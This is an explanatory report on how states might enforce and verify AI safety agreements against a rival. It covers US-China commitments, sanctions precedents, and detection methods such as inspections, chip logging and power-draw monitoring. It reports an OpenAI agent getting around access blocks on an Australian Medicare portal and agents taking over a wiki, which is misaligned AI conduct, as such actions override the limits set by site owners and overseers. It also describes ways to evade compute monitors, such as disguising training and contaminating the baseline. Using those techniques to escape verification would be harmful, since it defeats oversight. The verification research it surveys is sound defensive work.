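# Whether Outside Powers Would Enforce AI Safety Agreements Inside a Rival State

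## What does it mean to enforce an AI agreement inside a rival state?

In an AI safety agreement between states, each government promises to limit the AI systems that it, its army or its companies build or run. Enforcement means imposing a penalty or a physical limit on a state to end, punish or deter a breach. Regulators, police and courts do this within a country, but between countries it falls to outside powers, which are states or organizations of states with no authority over the territory where the AI system runs. Governments have struggled with the same problem in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control for more than sixty years, and most of the useful concepts come from there. The United States and China have no binding AI treaty, so an example has to be invented.

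Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, agree that neither will run AI systems able to do AI research on their own, unless a person can watch what the system is doing and shut it off. A year later, A's intelligence service learns that B is running such a system without those safeguards, in a data centre near a provincial city in B. The data centre belongs to a private company, which also uses it to serve banks and hospitals. The system has so far hurt nobody outside B, but A wants it switched off.

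### Four steps

A gets what it wants only if four conditions are met: B has made a commitment that covers what it is doing, someone has evidence of a breach, someone judges that the evidence establishes a breach, and someone responds. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are present, which is easy to overlook when all four are called "enforcement".

A commitment can be so vague that no one can tell whether a state has broken it. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took this to mean that no "major military operation" should start without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military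 AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Even perfect intelligence about a drone attack would not settle whether the attack was "major". Differences between translations can also cause disputes. In *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), Edward Ifft, a retired US State Department official, recalls that the Limited Test Ban Treaty had "debris" in its English text and "osadki" in its Russian one. The two words differ slightly in meaning, and the difference fed disputes over whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. In the case of A and B, the word "watch" could cause similar disputes.

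There is no usable evidence if A never learns of the system, or if A knows about it but cannot show anyone how it knows. Intelligence services protect their sources, and Ifft thinks they will never share everything with an international body. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors information that would incriminate the Iraqi government but failed to provide it. An outsider cannot tell whether the United States released only part of what it had or the information did not exist.

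Arms controllers distinguish monitoring, which means gathering data, from verification in the strict sense, which Ifft describes as a judgement "made at the political level". (In common usage "verification" covers both.) Under the bilateral treaties he describes, inspectors may record an "ambiguity", but governments decide whether to call it a "violation". Sometimes the ambiguity is never resolved. In 1982 the United Nations sent experts to Southeast Asia to find out whether the use of "yellow rain", a suspected toxic weapon, had broken the ban on biological weapons, and they came back without a clear answer.

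AI makes it harder to decide whose breach it is. If the company in B's provincial city removed the safeguards by itself, it is unclear whether B has broken its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a duty to report breaches as the test. A host government should usually notice a breach in its own territory sooner than an international verifier would, so if it stays silent, outsiders may infer that it is complicit. That inference is reasonable, but it generously assumes that B's ministries know what B's laboratories are doing.

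Enforcement can still fail at the response stage, even after everyone has agreed on the facts. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Neither had acted when Ifft wrote two years later. The strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem in 1961, when he asked what was supposed to happen after detection. He warned that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). Much of the technical work on AI agreements stops short of his question. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement aside, apart from a short list of options, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes it from its scope.

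A state can also respond when the earlier steps have failed. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after attacks on its embassies in Africa, and Roberts recounts that it apparently never persuaded critics that the plant was connected to weapons. So an observer can infer very little from A's willingness to act about whether B is guilty.

### What B is running

The system in the data centre is a trained model in use. Developers train a model by exposing it to very large amounts of text, images or other data until it learns patterns it can apply. For the most advanced models, training is often the stage that takes the most compute, which is the processing work needed to make or run AI. Inference comes after training, when the finished model takes in new material and does a job with it, such as answering a question or writing a program.

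Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the software and enough chips can run the model. Weights are data and take up little space, so a copy can survive the destruction of the building where the model was running.

AI chips are the bulky part of an AI system. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and are used for both training and inference. A data centre houses thousands of them, along with the servers, cables and cooling equipment they need. Some data centres belong to a hyperscaler, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Alibaba Cloud that provides computing to many customers. These definitions follow the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress and the public.

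The agreement between A and B limits deployment, meaning the use of a finished system, but not development. Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules of both types. A development rule might govern the data or code used in training, and a deployment rule might require a developer to filter users' requests to a model or check its outputs. A "halt" can cover both by forbidding further training and large-scale use of a model while its risks remain unmanageable.

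Whether the agreement limits deployment or development matters a good deal for enforcement. B breaks a deployment limit for as long as the system runs, so switching it off ends the breach. B breaks a development limit during training, and no penalty can undo that once the weights exist. But a limit on deployment alone lets B build the forbidden system and keep it unused. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has a similar gap. It forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for one, and Ifft notes that even clear evidence of preparations gives no grounds for requesting an inspection. Under a deployment limit, A might likewise watch B assemble the chips, hire the staff and train the model, and have no breach to object to.

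Who uses the system also matters. When a company sells a model to the public, A's officials can open an account and try it, and they can read what customers, journalists and researchers report. They can do neither when a system is used only inside a ministry, an army or the laboratory that built it. All of these uses are domestic deployment, the running of an AI system inside a state's own borders, but scholars have studied use inside the developer's laboratory most closely. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work.

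Such systems often run with fewer restrictions than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies build to comply with any request, and internal systems that can change code or launch new training runs. They are also likely to be the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, expects companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first. If that is right, A will be least able to see the systems it has most reason to fear.

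B could also claim that the whole project is research. Domestic law already handles this claim poorly. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development, and Kwon and Casper found that a 2025 US federal bill had no means of enforcement against systems that a company used only internally. If negotiators borrowed their definitions from laws like these, they would give B this defence.

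### Why a domestic system is a hard target

The data centre is subject to B's sovereignty, meaning B's exclusive right to govern its own territory. A's inspectors cannot enter without B's permission, A's courts cannot order the company to do anything there, and A's police cannot seize the chips. A must therefore either get B's consent or act against B's will.

A data centre that runs a forbidden AI system also does lawful work, so cutting off its power would cut off the banks and hospitals that rely on it. Roberts described the same problem in chemical and biological arms control, where banned activity might take place in private facilities and the line between permitted and forbidden work is unclear, especially in biology. The problem is worse with data centres because the chips that run the forbidden system could run a permitted one an hour later. Baker and colleagues write of a "large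 leap" between finding a data centre and knowing what goes on inside.

The harm may also cross a border without anyone seeing it. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government portal for health statistics blocked it from some files. The agent got around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's own systems missed the intrusion, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. OpenAI noticed it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the work as an internal test, so the agent was not part of any product on sale.

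The damage was minor, and Australia and the United States are allies. The episode is instructive because Australia learned of it from the company. In another case that year, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story. A government hiding a treaty breach has much stronger reasons to keep quiet than OpenAI had.

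In the case of A and B, there may not even be an intrusion to find. A system that does AI research helps its owner build the next system, and Kwon and Casper stress that decisions about internal use affect which models exist later and how soon. The only danger to A could be that B's lead grows inside its own borders, or that B might lose control of what it is building. Both dangers are serious, but neither leaves physical damage to document.

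### Who would enforce, and what counts

A is the treaty partner, the state to which B made its promise. It has the strongest motive to act, and it can stop honoring its own commitments. But it is also B's rival, so others have reason to doubt its evidence. Roberts reported in 2001 that many friends of the United States found it chronically unreliable at confirming and sharing evidence of cheating, though he added that some must have found arguing about the evidence more convenient than acting on it.

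Third states could strengthen A's response if they cared enough. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. Countries seldom punish cheating that does not endanger them. AI might be different, because a system that escaped B's control could harm people anywhere. But governments will act only if they believe in that danger, and many lack the experts to judge it for themselves. Ifft, for example, wondered how Bolivia was supposed to assess technical claims about Iran.

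International bodies are better placed to judge breaches than to punish them. After inspectors failed to find the weapons that the United States had alleged were in Iraq, Ifft concluded that most of the world would trust the findings of a respected international body over those of any single country. But the IAEA mostly refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

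A protest is not enforcement in the sense used here. Australia's prime minister expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, and his government set up a task force. Neither step penalized anyone, although the criminal case that the task force is considering could. Requests for clarification and demands for an inspection are not enforcement either, because they are ways of gathering evidence. Public shaming is a borderline case. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) counted world opinion among the consequences of getting caught, but he expected little from it because he thought the public's memory was short.

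Sanctions count as enforcement if their purpose is to end, punish or deter a breach of the agreement. The purpose matters because rivals hurt each other for many reasons. When the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in November 2026, the measure was competition, however much it harmed China, because it was not a response to a broken AI agreement.

Iklé also distinguished between restoring the balance and going further. If A answers B's breach by running an unsafe system of its own, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the agreement. Iklé doubted that restoring the balance would deter anyone, since a cheat who expects nothing worse loses little by trying. In this case it would also leave the world with two dangerous systems instead of one. To make B worse off than if it had kept its promise, A has to go further, for instance with heavier sanctions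 or a larger arms programme.

Attacking the data centre, by computer code or by missile, is also enforcement. Unlike a sanction, an attack can stop the system even if B does not change its mind. It is also an act of force on the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and B may respond in kind. Strategists use "escalation" to mean the growth of such a dispute into a wider or more violent one, up to nuclear war.

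## What have rival powers agreed on AI, and is any of it enforced?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their governments should talk about AI, and that they should have a way to contact each other when an AI system causes trouble. American officials say the two leaders also reached understandings on military AI and on "joint guardrails". None of these agreements limits which AI systems either country may train or run. Many other states have joined a convention on AI and human rights or take part in a UN process, but neither restrains a rival's most dangerous projects.

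| Commitment | Parties | What they promised | Legal force | Monitoring | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | US, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | None | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | To exchange views and to set up a line for incidents | Political, in parallel statements | None announced | None |
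| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | US, China | Humans in military decisions; future "joint guardrails" | Oral, as US officials describe them | None announced | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, UK and EU, but not China | AI use that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify | Each party's own reports | None |
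| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | UN member states | A yearly scientific report and meetings | Non-binding | None | None |

### The nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. China's official summary also included the nuclear point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

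The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an army could still let AI detect incoming missiles, rank targets and advise the president. Compliance is nearly impossible to check from outside, because a foreign government cannot see whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command bunker. Both sides will probably keep the promise anyway out of self-interest, since neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. But self-interest would not stop a government from running an AI system that it thought would put it ahead.

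### The incident channel and the dialogue

The September 2026 agreement came out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Chinese and American trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up an AI dialogue there and held its first session. Donald Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents at a summit in Washington.

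Each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, which are nearly identical. They describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's name for all AI, however capable. The Chinese text keeps "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term.

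Neither passage defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

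Such a channel could still prevent a war. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. It is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A fast, trusted line would help. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

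The channel is of little use for enforcement because it carries only what a government chooses to send, and a government that is deliberately breaking a promise will not report it. Even for accidents, its value depends on who staffs it and how much each government cares about it, as Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

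Trump ruled out anything stronger. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Prosecutors at the DOJ, the US Department of Justice, can charge an American company but cannot shut down a Chinese data centre. After the summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and indicated that he would limit what the United States shared with China.

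A leader who thinks he is winning has a reason to refuse limits, and so does a rival that thinks it can still catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes China thinks it can. He told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees some benefit in Trump's confidence, because it leaves him freer to approve talks. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

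### What happened in Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the upcoming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed on AI differ.

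Bessent gave the most specific account, in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times reported him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that picks its own target would break the first but might well comply with the second.

Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone from September more than a change of position, since he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China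 leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Chinese account is more guarded. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two men agreed. Its report does not mention military AI, joint guardrails or the dialogue. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* instead interprets the Chinese readout as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI.

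Very little of this is in writing. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. China's foreign ministry did record an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but without details or a timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The leaders did issue a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

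Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Leaders do reach private understandings, and his account fits what Xi says in public about human control. But if American intelligence later found a Chinese weapon system that could start a major attack by itself, China could answer that it had never accepted a rule against one. The United States would have only its own officials' word that it had. Enforcement would stall over whether China had agreed to the rule, before anyone looked at the evidence that it had broken it.

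It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The White House had announced the next exchange "by November", and China's commerce ministry had promised it before the end of that month. Bessent and He may have held it alongside the summit, or the two governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. Neither Xinhua's report nor the press accounts of Trump's and Bessent's remarks afterwards describe a separate session, a shared testing method or a working incident line. The only concrete step on AI that week was the United States' tighter limits on chip exports to China, which took effect on the day the leaders met.

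### The convention and the UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty that takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States signed it under Biden, but China took no part in the drafting.

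The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It calls for safeguards such as risk assessments and ways for people to complain. But a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention also does not cover national defence or, in most cases, research on systems not yet in use. In the example of states A and B, B could claim any of these exemptions for its data centre. For the systems that the convention does cover, each government reports on itself to a conference of the parties, which cannot send inspectors or impose fines. Governments are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

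The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year. The resolution requires their report to be "non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell a government what to do about it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a series of meetings where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The panel cannot demand a company's records or enter a laboratory, and the dialogue cannot make binding rules.

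The panel could still be useful to a future treaty. Its scientists are respected and could explain to governments without their own experts why a certain kind of system is dangerous, but they could not tell those governments whether a rival state is running one.

### The Xinjiang blacklist

Governments have also acted against foreign AI when there was no agreement to enforce. On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology covered by export rules. Twenty of them were police and other public security bodies in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, and SenseTime,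 Megvii and Yitu, which develop facial recognition. The department accused the 28 of involvement in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance.

This is probably the closest precedent for outside enforcement against domestic deployment. Chinese authorities used the systems inside China, and the people harmed lived there, but a foreign government still imposed a penalty. China denied the abuses and demanded that the United States reverse the decision, but the dispute did not spread far. Four days after the announcement, Trump presented the outline of a trade deal with China.

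The financial costs to the blacklisted companies were bearable. Hikvision's reported revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. Its growth nearly stopped in 2022 and its profit fell by almost a quarter, though China's pandemic lockdowns hurt many companies that year. Megvii's application to list its shares in Hong Kong lapsed in early 2020, and the blacklisting may have contributed. SenseTime had to postpone its share sale in December 2021, after the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, but it raised about $740 million later that month.

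There is little sign that the blacklist changed the Chinese government's behavior. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that the conditions for serious violations in Xinjiang remained in place. The blacklist did not stop the authorities, though it may have slowed them somewhat, since nobody can observe how much surveillance equipment they would have bought without it.

The United States also held back from harsher measures. In June 2020 Axios asked Trump why he had not imposed Treasury sanctions on Chinese officials over the camps, and he replied that he had been in the middle of a major trade deal. His government sanctioned several officials the following month, when the first part of that deal was already signed. Trade interests were enough to delay a penalty, even without a threat of war. The officials who run the 2026 AI dialogue also negotiate over tariffs and soybeans,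 and they would face the same temptation to delay a complaint about AI.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's dispute with OpenAI over the Medicare portal concerned a system that ran abroad but caused damage in Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable". In addition to the complaint to OpenAI's chief executive and the task force, his government was planning tighter rules for AI by November, Information Age reported.

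All of this was aimed at a company. Albanese did not have to accuse the United States of anything, because nobody suggested that Washington had ordered the intrusion, and no treaty made Washington answerable for it. The two countries are allies, so there was no danger of war. The harm occurred on Australian soil, which gave Australia a claim to apply its own criminal law. OpenAI sells its products to Australians, so Australia can restrict that business.

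State A has none of these advantages. B is a nuclear-armed rival, its system has harmed nobody abroad, and the company that runs it may have no customers or property within A's reach. Australia's reaction is therefore weak evidence about what A would do. It does suggest that even an easy case can move slowly, since almost three months passed before the government knew there was anything to respond to.

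## Could an outside power detect a breach in time?

An outside power would probably notice a rival building a very large AI data centre. With the rival's cooperation and some years of engineering, it could probably also check whether anyone was training a forbidden model there. In the example of states A and B, B's breach is harder to detect because B is running a finished model in a building that A already knows about.

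Whether detection comes in time depends on breakout time, which is how long a state takes to get a forbidden capability after deciding to break a limit. A can use a method that takes three months to raise an alarm if B needs a year to break out, but if B needs only a week, the alarm will come almost three months too late.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten verification methods and sorts them by the access they need. A state can use some of them alone, while others need the suspect's permission or special features in the chips. Later researchers have filled in many details, but this sorting is still useful because it shows how much A can learn if B refuses to help.

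### What A can learn without B's help

Arms controllers call a state's own tools for watching another state from outside "national technical means." For AI, Wasil and colleagues include among these satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records, bank transfers and whistleblowers. Governments already use all of these for other purposes.

Satellite images help because chips give off a lot of heat and much of the cooling equipment sits outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a site must be to blend in. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with the equivalent of 100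 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier the paper cites recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Those figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined government could put it underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or build it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records narrow the possibilities somewhat. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million untraced, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI, but how much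 more is secret.

None of this helps A much in the example, because A already knows where the data centre is, and the roof looks the same whichever model is running inside. Cyber espionage might reveal more, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that it can give a state reliable, continuing access to details of all the computing in a rival's data centres.

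A's best chance of detecting a breach in time may be a tip from an insider. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues count them among the methods closest to ready. Their success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. B could also stop its engineers from contacting anyone abroad, and an engineer who did so anyway would risk prosecution as a spy. Wasil and colleagues mention regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy, but those need B's permission.

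A treaty can at least protect this kind of monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied a database of 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's national technical means and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties, so A and B would have models to copy, but the drafters of a global AI treaty would not.

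### What inspectors can learn

A needs B's consent to inspect sites on B's territory, which B would normally give in the treaty. B first declares its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, check their serial numbers against B's declaration, seal equipment and install cameras. If A suspects an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice.

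Cold War rivals accepted surprisingly close inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections lasted thirteen years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and not continuous. Cameras cover some of the time between visits. Inspectors could be hard to recruit because AI companies may pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

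Inspectors can establish how many chips a site has and whether they are switched on, but not what they are computing, and B can falsify the logs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have not requested challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They therefore propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. B, as a great power, could still refuse entry, which would look suspicious but would not show A what was inside.

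### Devices on and around the chips

Engineers hope to close this gap with devices that record what the chips do. The most direct approach is to put the recorder inside the chip, where security features could log the code it runs. Some AI chips already have such features. But A must trust that B's chips keep accurate logs, and B must trust that the logging circuits contain no back door. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New designs would also take several years to make up a meaningful share of the chips in use.

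Devices outside the chip are easier to trust because they can use older, simpler electronics that both sides inspect or even build together. One design taps the network cables, turns all the data passing through into short codes called hashes, and timestamps each one. A hash does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. A could then choose some of B's past jobs, have a trusted computer run them again, and compare the results with the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this idea to all traffic in and out of a data centre. If B can match all of that traffic to declared jobs, A can be satisfied that B ran nothing else there. The method does not address undeclared data centres.

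A simpler device limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires far less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. These chips could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.

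The most recently tested method measures electricity use. In a large training run, the chips compute together, pause to share results and start again about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. A service that handles many users' requests doesn't show this pattern.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most effective was to scatter small updates, each changing only part of the model, through a lot of ordinary inference. This cut detection to between 48% and 88%, depending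 on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the operator's declared work and set an alarm for anything that looked different, so the inspector did not have to guess how a cheat might behave. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "normal" work, the monitor can stop detecting training and give no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, adding just 18 contaminated five-second samples to 340 clean ones was enough to cause this.

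Both experiments used one chip. A government is more likely to get a meter on a whole building's power supply, and the evidence for that case comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a data centre that varies the work in each training step to hide the regular pattern in its power use. Even against the strongest version of this method, a day of monitoring detected at least 87% of the training runs. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding its training also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

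Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy that an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, and B controls all of these. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a meter might fail to exclude. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's capacity for declared work, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden jobs may use a faster number format. A more concrete cheating schedule hid at least 41%. If the inspector can rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to about 6%. So the meter becomes a strong tool only if B also agrees to the reruns and the other restrictions.

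Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical devices until research has advanced considerably. Experiments in 2026 produced encouraging early results, but no one has yet shown that these devices work in a large data centre owned by a hostile government.

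### The MIRI draft and its arithmetic

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine many of these methods in a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

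The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need monitoring and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs have no requirements. For models that already exist when the treaty begins, the ban on further training starts at 10^23. These limits are low enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

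The draft also limits chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to find and gather these clusters, and must then update their lists at least every 90 days. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, its owner must switch it off. (The draft has penalties as well, starting with diplomatic pressure and sanctions.)

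The limit of 16 is meant to make a secret training run too slow to be worthwhile. Suppose an H100 can do 990 trillion operations per second, as the draft defines it, and about 40% of this goes into useful training. Each chip then does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Suppose also that the chips run day and night and that linking many of them doesn't slow them down. For the last column of the table, suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year.

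| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match that capability two years later | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 hours | Mostly, unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 19 hours | Doubtful |
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 days | Very hard |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 days | Almost impossible from outside |

With 10,000 chips, B could break the ban in three days, so A needs to find a site of that size while B is still building it. A site with 1,000 chips is worse for A, because it is hard to see from above and B would need only a month to break the ban there.

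Sixteen chips become less safe as algorithms improve. Training a model that was ordinary in 2025 would now take them five years, and few governments would wait that long. Scher and colleagues put the time at two years, because they assume a faster number format and 50% utilization. Algorithms matter more than either assumption. If they improve sixfold a year, after two years B would need only a thirty-sixth of the compute, or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would still require B to report a run of that size and get approval from inspectors on site. But it exempts clusters of 16 chips from routine monitoring, so if B didn't report the run, no inspector would be there to notice it. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the run would take about 200 days.

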